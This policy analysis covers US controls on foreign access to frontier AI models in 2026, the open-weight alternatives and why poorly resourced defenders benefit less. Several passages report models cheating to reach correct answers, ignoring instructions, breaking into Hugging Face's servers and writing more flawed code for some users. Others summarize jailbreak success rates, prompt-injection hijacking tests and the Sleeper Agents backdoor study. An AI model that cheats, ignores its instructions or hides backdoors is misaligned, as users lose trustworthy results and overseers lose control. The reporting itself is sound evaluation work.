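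Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, had been using Fable 5. It sued on June 23, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, leaving the legal question unresolved.

These objections seem strong, but they did little to protect foreign users at the time. Breaking export law can bring criminal penalties, so companies usually comply before contesting an order. Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding but complied within hours.

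### What happened to allied users

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had just secured a place in Project Glasswing. Anthropic had told the European Commission at the end of May that the agency would get Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Within days of the directive, ENISA learned that it could no longer get access. Techzine reported that at least some existing Glasswing members could still use the older Mythos Preview, and the industrial security company Dragos confirmed that it was one of them. ENISA did not have access to the older model either.

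The end of the export controls did not immediately give ENISA access, because Mythos 5 went back only to approved American organizations. On July 1 a Commission spokesperson said that the EU hoped to intensify its talks with Anthropic and could meanwhile use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 around September, about three months late, but did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. Washington was only partly responsible for the delay. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* notes that Anthropic and the EU also spent months negotiating the nature and scope of the access.

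Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, but in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, "because they're American companies." Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1.

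The administration dropped the request within about three weeks, according to a Telegraph report cited by Reuters in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The request was a stranger restriction than the one on ENISA because the British institute was looking for faults in the models, and American users would have benefited from anything it found.

### Voluntary testing and the staged release of GPT-5.6

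Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which was supposed to make government testing voluntary. It told national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking skills. A developer could ask whether an unreleased model was capable enough to qualify and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before wider release. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, points out that this gives the US government access ahead of every other trusted partner, and that the threshold for inclusion is secret.

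An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The White House canceled its signing hours beforehand, after Sacks and technology executives objected. The president signed the shorter version twelve days later. One worry was that a voluntary review would become a licensing system, so the final text says that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. Just Security argues that the president could not have imposed either through this order, because the order cites no law that would allow it.

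In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners, and the company agreed to a staggered release. The offices asked because the model's abilities were "Mythos-like," according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI shared the names of proposed customers and the government gave feedback. The model had not reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability under OpenAI's own rules. In tests on Firefox and Chrome it found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one.

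The limited release of GPT 5.6 began on June 26. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the model while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. The model went on general release on July 9. Reports described this as approval from the administration, but Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* quoted a White House official who objected that "no such permission is required or granted." A week earlier, though, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

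Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI's cooperation was not really voluntary, since the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. That threat probably mattered, but it can't be the whole explanation. Axios's source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic lost its models. A company with government contracts also has many other reasons to stay on good terms with the administration. OpenAI said publicly that it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default.

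### The rules in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no federal law requires a developer to get a license before releasing a model. The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear in mid-October which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

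The review process reportedly applies only to closed models, which developers keep on their own servers (TechCentral.ie, *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release*, 2026). This limit is odd if the purpose is to control dangerous abilities, because a government can still restrict a closed model after its release, as it did with Fable 5, but can keep an open-weight model out of the wrong hands only before it is published.

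The US government also helps decide who joins the developers' own programs. In July, CNBC's sources said new partners in Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak needed government approval, though the White House called participation voluntary (The Next Web, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). Since October, Anthropic's published rules have mentioned government review only for the top tier.

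In October, a new White House task force adopted a charter and announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models. On December 3, its chairs and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of an accord with the frontier developers, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding.

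Commerce also still has its export-control power and can pull back access again when it sees fit, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* noted after the June controls ended. A hospital in Spain cannot look up the conditions under which it might lose a model, because there is no published rule.

### Brief security measures or revocable access

On a generous reading, these were short, hurried precautions against technology that had only just become dangerous. The government wanted American defenders to have a head start on rivals. It intervened when it learned of a possible flaw in the safeguards, and stopped once the developer had fixed it. The dates mostly support this reading. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, GPT-5.6 had a limited release for 13, and the request about British testing lasted less than a month. Foreign customers can now buy public models much stronger than the ones Commerce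 withdrew.

Critics reply that the interruptions matter, however long they lasted, because the government showed it could cut off foreign users without warning and without having to explain why, and it accepted no limits on doing so again. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly told the other G7 leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked that trusted partners take part in setting the controls "rather than having something that gets imposed."

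Access controls also raise concerns about favoritism. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when the June directive was issued, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the directive. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes a hypothetical administration that gives one political party early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the other. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but nothing in the published rules would prevent it. The suspicion that the government had singled out Anthropic weakened two weeks later, when OpenAI had to limit its own model, although OpenAI received a request rather than an order like Anthropic's.

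People with different politics criticized the process. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but warned of "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking," according to Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models*. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described the process as an informal licensing regime without consistent rules. Even Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but only under a law that sets out a fair, transparent procedure based on technical facts.

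The two readings are compatible, and the record supports much of both. The measures were brief for ordinary customers, but security agencies in allied countries waited longer, and delay harms them most. The Council on Foreign Relations article cites estimates that China's best models are three to eight months behind America's. If hostile states get a comparable model after that interval, a three-month wait like ENISA's takes up between three eighths and all of a defender's time to prepare.

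Evidence that the United States has lost its allies' trust is thinner. It consists mostly of complaints, and governments keep buying many things they complain about. In late June, while the controls were still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI. ENISA kept negotiating for access to Mythos until it succeeded. A. J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments would work with American systems where they could and build around the gaps. This is plausible, though Cohere would benefit if they did.

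A law could make the government's power to restrict models more predictable. In July, after the Hugging Face break-in, a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. The Center for American Progress wants any new power of this kind to come with mandatory disclosure and court review. Such safeguards would help American developers most. Foreign users would gain clearer rules and perhaps some warning, but Congress would still write those rules for American purposes.

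### China's different form of control

China could presumably restrict foreign access to its models in much the same way. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what each user sees, to its list of technologies that need an export license, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok. It is much less clear how far China now limits what its AI developers may offer foreigners, or what it would do if one of them built a model as good at hacking as Mythos.

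An order like the June directive would be largely useless for the best-known Chinese models because they are open-weight. A foreign company that has downloaded a copy can keep running it whatever Beijing decides. Khawam (2026) emphasizes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls on such models have to work at other points.

Users of Chinese models are still not independent. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) compares China's strategy to how its telecoms company Huawei expanded abroad. China gives the model away, sells the products and services around it, and gains influence from the resulting dependence. A ministry that has built its systems on a free Chinese model can keep its current version, but it needs someone to supply the next one. Beijing could stop future releases, and without updates the ministry's model would gradually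 fall behind those that attackers use.

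## What excluded states and organizations use instead

A state or company that cannot get a frontier model can download an open-weight model, rent an older closed one or try to build its own. The strongest objection to worrying about concentrated access is that AI capability spreads to these alternatives so fast that excluded users only have to wait a little. The objection holds if the alternatives arrive soon, cost little to run and reliably serve their users.

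### How long the wait is

Excluded states and organizations wait about three or four months for an open-weight model to match the general ability of a publicly available closed model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a broad index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Since 2024, several flagship open-weight models have been two to six months behind at release.

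Other methods give similar estimates. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) bases its estimate on the length of tasks that models can complete. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, and their task length was doubling every 5.5 months, so their lead was equivalent to about 4.4 months of progress.

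These figures probably make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten months on the private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, which could explain the difference. Results in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), fit this explanation. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on a public test of fixing software bugs (75% against 81%) but 36 points behind on a private test of rewriting programs in another language (42% against 78%).

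The comparisons also leave out models that developers keep for themselves or share only with selected partners. Organizations outside the trusted-access programs are therefore further behind the members than these averages suggest.

Open-weight models take longer to catch up in computer security. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months in 2025. But the closed models it matched all came out before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large advances. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that the newer GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the closed frontier. The gap may therefore have stopped narrowing, but the two estimates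 use different tests, so they don't show that it widened.

Advanced cyber capabilities spread in less than the 6 to 12 months that Anthropic had predicted in June. By late September, its own researchers thought another company had come close to its Mythos models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was good at building complete attacks without human help.

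### The British and American tests of Kimi K3

A government cannot tell what a substitute model can do from its lag in months. The most detailed public assessment of what a large open-weight model can do is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which UK AISI and CAISI published in July, a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights.

ExploitBench tests how far models can exploit 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. For each one, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch for it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the share of milestones it reaches, from crashing the program to taking control of it. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious milestone, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The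 most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

The other test simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 computers. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models succeeded in six and seven. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work in either test.

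The simulated network was an easy target. Nobody was defending it, there was no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had built in a route to the end. Kimi K3 also started with a foothold inside the network. The result therefore shows that it can sometimes break into a small, weakly defended organization, and many real organizations fit that description.

The institutes had also switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which ordinary customers face, to measure the models' full ability. For someone without trusted access, the practical gap between the American and Chinese models is therefore smaller than their scores imply, and the weaker Chinese model may be more useful on some tasks.

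GLM-5.3 has since overtaken Kimi K3 in this field. The AI security firm Irregular ran it through 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though the leading closed models still did better.

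### What the substitutes cost

Open-weight models are usually cheaper to use than closed models of similar ability. Using advertised prices, UK AISI estimated that one 100-million-token attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. On shorter tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about a 45th as much.

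The cost of training a model of a given quality is falling too. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an older estimate that better algorithms halve the necessary computing about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model takes an eighth as much computing two years later. A model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost less than ten million in 2026.

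The cost of the hardware and energy for a leading model's final training run has risen about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. Staying at the frontier is therefore getting more expensive, but a determined state can build something like last year's model at a price that keeps falling.

The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, according to an index cited by Woodward and Rogoyski from the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. The 50 top-ranked general-purpose models all come from those two countries.

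Hardware requirements limit what users can do with a free open-weight model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on groups of at least 64 AI chips. A small ministry will not own that much hardware, so it will probably rent time from a cloud company, which can monitor its customers, limit their use or cut them off. Users of an open-weight model are fully independent of outside companies only if they also have their own hardware to run it.

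### Whether the substitutes are aligned

Capable AI could spread quickly without aligned assistance spreading with it. A model can fall short of alignment by helping its users hurt other people or by working against the users themselves.

Fairly consistent evidence suggests that Chinese open-weight models have gaps in their safeguards against helping users harm others. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious requests, it refused most of them, even when testers used public tricks for getting around refusals. But it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to build attacks without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude.

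Anthropic competes with the maker of GLM-5.3, and CAISI belongs to a government that wants the world to buy American models. UK AISI has less of a stake, but safeguards hardly hindered its tests of open-weight models either. Refusals matter less for open-weight models anyway, because anyone who runs one on their own machines can remove them.

An excluded defender will care more about whether the model serves its user. One danger is hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document and an AI agent that reads it carries them out. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models found that agents built on them were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models. GLM-5.2 did much better. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on it in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, and none succeeded. GLM-5.2 held out longer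 than other open-weight models against attacks that an automated system kept refining, but not as long as the American closed models.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so its results may not apply to the developer's online service, which might add filters or handle requests differently.

These models also don't always do what the user asked. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that in other tests by Irregular, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored its instructions and sometimes cheated to get correct answers. Moonshot warns that its Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous. The problem isn't limited to Chinese models, since the models that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July were OpenAI's.

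A more worrying possibility is that a model treats some users worse than others. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike published a test in which it gave DeepSeek-R1 ordinary programming tasks, with and without irrelevant political details about the customer. Without those details, 19% of the programs had security flaws. When the prompt said that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27%. CrowdStrike thought this might be an accidental result of training the model to follow the Communist Party's line.

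DeepSeek-R1 is an old model, and the test does not show how current Chinese models behave. If about one program in five has a flaw even without a political detail, every user needs to review the code before running it. A Tibetan organization would need to do more of this review than other users, but it could not learn this from its own experience because it would never see the code the model writes for others.

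### Languages with little training data

A model can also be well aligned in English and much less so in other languages. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated 520 harmful requests into languages that are rare in training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Fewer than 1% of the requests got a harmful answer in English, but 79% did when an attacker could try several of the rarer languages. GPT-4's safety training had evidently not carried over to these languages, even though the model could understand them.

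Quality can also suffer. *IrokoBench* (Adelani et al., 2024) tested models on reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge in African languages. The best open-weight model scored less than two thirds as high as GPT-4o, the best closed model. Both studies used models that are long out of date, and current ones surely do better. But the *IrokoBench* result is a reason not to assume that if open-weight models lag closed ones by three months in English, the lag is the same in Zulu.

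Commercial developers have little reason to improve AI for a language that few paying customers speak. Mozilla cites a New Zealand broadcaster that has been building its own speech models for te reo Māori. A license keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. Open-weight models help because anyone can train them further on local data, whereas the maker of a closed model decides how far customers can adapt it.

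### Whether a foreign government can check an American model

Most published tests of national bias check Chinese models for Chinese influence. A government in Africa or Europe has the same reason to ask whether an American model serves the ministry that uses it, the company that made it or the US government.

It is very hard for a foreign ministry to check whether a closed model has been turned against it. The ministry can send questions and study the answers, but it cannot inspect the weights or confirm that it is using the same version it tested last month. Its requests also pass through the developer's servers. On this point, Woodward and Rogoyski draw on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argue that a state at the hub of a network can cut others off or watch what they send. The United States' decision to cut off access in June was widely noticed, but a ministry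 might never find out that someone was reading its requests. No case of an American developer turning a model against a foreign government is publicly known, though outsiders would have difficulty discovering one.

Testing can limit the risk in ordinary work. Suppose a ministry checks 3,000 randomly chosen tasks and finds no sabotage. A model that sabotaged one task in a thousand would pass that check only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰), so the ministry can be fairly confident that the true rate is below one in a thousand. Such testing doesn't help against a model that misbehaves only on a rare trigger, such as the name of a particular agency. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior.

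An open-weight model can also contain a hidden trigger, but its user can keep the exact copy that passed the tests, run it without an internet connection and let independent researchers examine it. A cautious government therefore has to choose between American closed models, which did better in the published tests, and Chinese open-weight models, which are easier to check and impossible to withdraw. American open-weight models such as Ergo avoid part of this trade-off for those willing to accept a lag of about six months.

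The United States takes similar precautions. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs its national security agencies to use models from several suppliers and to keep operational control of the systems that run them. Other governments have started to build the expertise to judge models for themselves. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation of GLM-5.3 on October 30 and found it more than twice as good at writing attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

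### Building national capability

The remaining alternative is for a state to build its own AI. Woodward and Rogoyski, two academics at the University of Surrey, conclude that only the United States and China are on a believable path to an independent frontier model. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs three to five billion dollars and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, the main part of its public AI computing, uses about 5 megawatts. Colossus 2, one of the largest American sites, has around 550,000 current chips, several times as many as the European Union plans for each of its "gigafactories."

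A country can spend heavily on AI and still depend on foreign suppliers. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, but it still uses American chips and had to accept limits on its cooperation with China. About 70% of the national AI projects in the Center for a New American Security's index have a foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners are American. A country that builds a data center to avoid relying on American cloud companies may come to depend on American chipmakers instead.

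Woodward and Rogoyski therefore divide national control into parts that a state can buy separately. Their cost figures are rough.

| Form of control | What the state gets | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running models at home | Computers under national control that serve open-weight or licensed models to government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Data and law | Control over sensitive data, and legal power to audit AI systems | Modest |
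| National models | Open-weight models adapted to local languages and needs | Under $10 million per model |
| Evaluation and talent | People who can test, adapt and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars per year |
| Training at the frontier | A model that competes with the world's best | Billions of dollars, rising every year |

Excluded states combine the measures they can afford, so that losing one source of AI weakens their defenses without removing them. Important organizations should use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer states, and keep an open-weight model in reserve. The state should store the weights itself, own enough chips to run them and regularly practice switching over. Small countries can share the cost of computers with their neighbors. Governments should also negotiate for published criteria, advance warning and exemptions for allies before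 any future restriction. None of this should take money from basic security, which Woodward and Rogoyski think almost certainly buys a poor country more protection today than training a model would.

The reserve model would be good enough for much defensive work, such as sorting through security logs, reviewing code and deciding which patches to install first. Woodward and Rogoyski describe such a capability as "a floor, not parity," because attackers may get a stronger model.

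One of the plan's weaker parts is its reliance on a supplier from a different producer state. For an American ally, that means a Chinese company, with all the problems of trust described above. Washington could also object. In July 2026, amid reports that the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, a group representing 179 technology founders and companies wrote to oppose controls on publication itself. Mozilla says Washington debated a ban and decided against it. Such risks are why Woodward and Rogoyski want states to keep their own copies of the models, though a country would still need foreign chips to replace the ones that wear out.

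Negotiated guarantees of access may be the least dependable option, but they are the only one that provides a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI to satellite navigation. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and even after it stopped in 2000, it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. If allies did not trust American promises about GPS, they may not trust promises about AI, and they cannot afford to build their own frontier models.

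Woodward and Rogoyski also answer the objection that export controls on AI are bound to fail, as American controls on encryption software did in the 1990s. They accept that this may be true, but point out that the controls could fail slowly and that a country locked out for months during rapid progress suffers in the meantime. The lag figures support both points, since the waits are real but have so far been under a year. If progress slowed, an older model would remain adequate for longer and the problem would shrink, but there is little sign of a slowdown yet.

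### What African developers choose

African developers already combine substitutes in this way, mostly for practical reasons. China has courted their governments, and in July President Xi Jinping promised cooperation with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (Chatham House, *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3*, 2026). But Munga (2026) argues in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that developers pick Chinese models because Chinese companies offer more models they can afford, download and modify, not because they are taking China's side.

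Munga gives the example of Sunflower, a Ugandan model that works in several languages. Its developer built it on Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and then used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. The two cost about the same to train, but Gemma's smaller versions need less computing power to run and fit on a phone. They can also be trained to process speech, which matters where many people cannot read well.

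The switch is evidence against the fear that a country becomes dependent on China once its developers adopt a Chinese model. A developer who has collected language data can presumably reuse it with a different model, which is much easier than replacing a national telephone network. But this is only one case, and a ministry with many systems built around one model would find switching harder. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, has more than 150,000 models derived from Qwen and 83,000 derived from Google's. These totals show how popular Chinese models are, but they cover the whole world and don't show how many of the derived models are in serious use or how dependent users are on them.

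For translation, farming advice or a clinic's records, a cheap model that works in the right language may well be better than a frontier model that does not. Security work is more demanding, and a model small enough to run on a phone is unlikely to find the subtle flaws in a national payment system. For that job, the country still needs a large model, the chips to run it and engineers who can fix the flaws it finds.

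## Why weak defenders gain less even when they have access

A model that finds software flaws protects an organization only if somebody confirms that each flaw is real, writes a fix and installs it on every affected machine. If an attacker gets in first, somebody has to restore the systems. Big technology companies employ people for all of these jobs, but most organizations don't, so the same model protects them less.

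### From a model's output to protection

The software's makers usually handle the early steps, and many findings already get stuck there. According to Anthropic's running count of flaws in open-source software, its models had found 37,966 possible flaws by November 2 (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, most of which had not been independently checked, and had released fixes for 629, about one in eight.

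The count probably understates progress, since some of the reports were only days old. But there are too few people to do the work. Human review is the slowest part of the process, and by May some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

A software fix protects users only once they install it. In 2025, the more than 13,000 organizations studied by the telecoms company Verizon completely fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers have already exploited, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fix such a flaw rose from 32 days to 43, CyberScoop reported. Verizon's data predate the surge in AI-assisted flaw finding, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*, so AI does not explain the decline.

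Installing a repair is slow partly because it can break something else, so a careful administrator tests it first. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, give the example of a faulty CrowdStrike update that disrupted airports in 2024. Suppose a hospital's IT team can test and install 20 repairs a month, and 30 arrive. If AI raises the number arriving to 100, the team still installs 20, and its backlog grows by 80 a month instead of 10. The team gains only if AI also helps it work faster or pick the 20 that matter most.

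Some equipment never gets repaired. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 had a simple fix, but the flawed software was built into many other products, including industrial control systems. Owners of those products had to wait for the manufacturer to rebuild and test its own version, and some manufacturers had gone out of business.

When prevention fails, the outcome depends on how quickly someone notices. The International Monetary Fund paper *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026) cites CrowdStrike's estimate that attackers now take 29 minutes on average to move from the first computer they enter to others on the network. An organization with nobody on duty at night could lose most of its systems before the staff arrive. The paper therefore emphasizes dividing networks into sections, so that one break-in doesn't spread, and practicing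 recovery.

### Trailing-edge organizations

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) call organizations with old software, few security staff and slow repairs "trailing-edge organizations". They contrast these with companies such as Google, which treat security as essential to their business and can quickly adopt new methods. They argue that the usual debate about whether AI favors attackers or defenders matters little to trailing-edge organizations, because it assumes that defenders respond to danger by investing more.

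Large, wealthy organizations can also be weak defenders. In March 2017 the American credit-reporting agency Equifax received a government warning about a serious flaw in software it used. Its staff updated most systems within days but missed one old web application, because the company relied on employees to know which software each system ran. Attackers entered through that application in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax noticed 76 days later.

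Equifax had money, security engineers and regular audits. Years before the attack, one audit found eight weaknesses in how the company patched its software and recommended automated tools and a proper inventory. The company did not act on this advice in time. Two executives shared responsibility for patching and their departments communicated badly, problems that a better model for finding flaws would not have fixed.

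Murphy and Stone cite a 2025 UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), and 19% had given any staff security training in the past year. The newer edition, *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), puts two-factor authentication at 47%, but the figures for updates and training have barely changed, at 34% and 19%. Only a quarter of businesses have a formal plan for responding to an attack.

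### Why cheaper attacks reach neglected targets

Many organizations are badly defended, yet fewer have suffered serious attacks than one might expect. Murphy and Stone attribute this to a shortage of skilled attackers, whom vulnerable organizations far outnumbered. Someone had to choose the target, find a way through its network and work out what was worth stealing. Many people with those skills could earn a good living legally. Criminals also risked arrest, and governments sometimes restrained their own hackers to avoid diplomatic trouble.

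In simple terms, an attack pays when

*p* × *G* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance of success, *G* is what the attacker gains from a success, and *C* is the cost of trying, including the attacker's time and the risk of punishment. The following example uses invented numbers for three targets and two attack costs.

| Target | Chance of success | Gain if successful | Average profit at $10,000 per attack | Average profit at $100 per attack |
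|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | 2% | $2,000,000 | $30,000 | $39,900 |
| Rural clinic | 20% | $20,000 | −$6,000 | $3,900 |
| Small charity | 30% | $1,000 | −$9,700 | $200 |

When an attack costs $10,000, only the large company is worth attacking, although it is the best defended of the three. At $100 all three are, so the clinic's defenses are no longer adequate even though they haven't changed. An attacker breaks even when the success rate *p* equals *C*/*G*, the cost of an attempt divided by the gain from a success. At the higher cost, the clinic is not worth attacking as long as fewer than half of attempts succeed. At the lower cost, it has to keep the success rate below one in 200.

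Murphy and Stone expect AI to reduce *C* because attackers can hand most of the work to an AI system, people without technical skills can attempt attacks, and investigators lose clues such as a hacker's habits and working hours.

AI can also raise *p* by shortening the time between the announcement of a flaw and the first attacks that use it. One of the two authors used an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to exploit several serious flaws within hours, working only from their public descriptions and the code's change history. Installing fixes slowly was already costly before AI. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came two months after Microsoft had released a fix, but it still infected hundreds of thousands of computers and caused over $4 billion in losses. If attacks now follow announcements within hours, even a two-week update policy is too slow, and trailing-edge organizations have to install fixes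 faster than good defenders did in the past.

The formula leaves out some costs that AI may not reduce as much. An attacker still has to turn a break-in into money, and WannaCry's attackers collected only about $250,000 in ransom. The British survey also shows no surge in attacks. The share of businesses reporting ransomware, in which attackers lock an organization's files and demand payment, fell from 3% to 1% in the latest edition. But the interviews took place between August and December 2025, before the much stronger models of April 2026, so they are a weak test of the prediction. The survey does help explain the neglect, because the median cost of the worst breach or attack was £0 among businesses that noticed one.

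A manager could reasonably conclude that it is cheaper to spend the money only after an attack. Murphy and Stone reply that if many organizations are attacked at once, they will all try to hire the same few specialists, and that old systems can take years to replace. Much of the damage also falls on people outside the organization. In 2021, for example, an attack on Colonial Pipeline led to panic buying of gasoline across the American South.

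### Hospitals, water utilities, local governments and charities

Hospitals and utilities find it especially hard to install patches because their systems have to run all day. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that patching every flaw there is disruptive and often unnecessary. Operators need to know which flaws attackers are likely to use and how to protect a machine they can't patch, for example by disconnecting it from the internet. They can't learn either from a model that only produces a longer list of flaws.

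A mistake by a defensive tool could interrupt a water plant's supply, so engineers need somewhere safe to test the tool first. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest that national laboratories provide detailed simulations of control systems for this purpose. They also point out that a damaged water plant might take days to restore, while a well-protected power grid might recover in hours.

American local governments have lost some of their outside help with security. StateScoop reported that in 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ended its agreement with the nonprofit that runs MS-ISAC, a security information service for state and local governments. The agency now offers grants, free tools and direct assistance instead. A town with nobody to apply for grants or manage the work will find them harder to use.

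Charities are worse off than businesses on most measures in the British survey. Only 20% have a two-week update policy, and 25% pay an outside security provider, compared with 48% of businesses. Very small businesses have similar trouble finding staff. The person responsible for security works in IT at only 3% of them, and is more often the owner or chief executive. General Timothy Haugh, a former head of the US National Security Agency, expects AI to hit under-resourced sectors hardest and thinks they will need federal help, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*.

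### Poorer states

The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) raises the same concern about countries. Banks in poorer countries use much of the same software and the same cloud services as banks in rich ones, so they have the same flaws. But they have fewer security staff, and their supervisors have fewer experts. They also rely more on small vendors for custom financial software, and these vendors tend to be slow to release fixes. The paper warns that attackers may deliberately target regions with weaker defenses.

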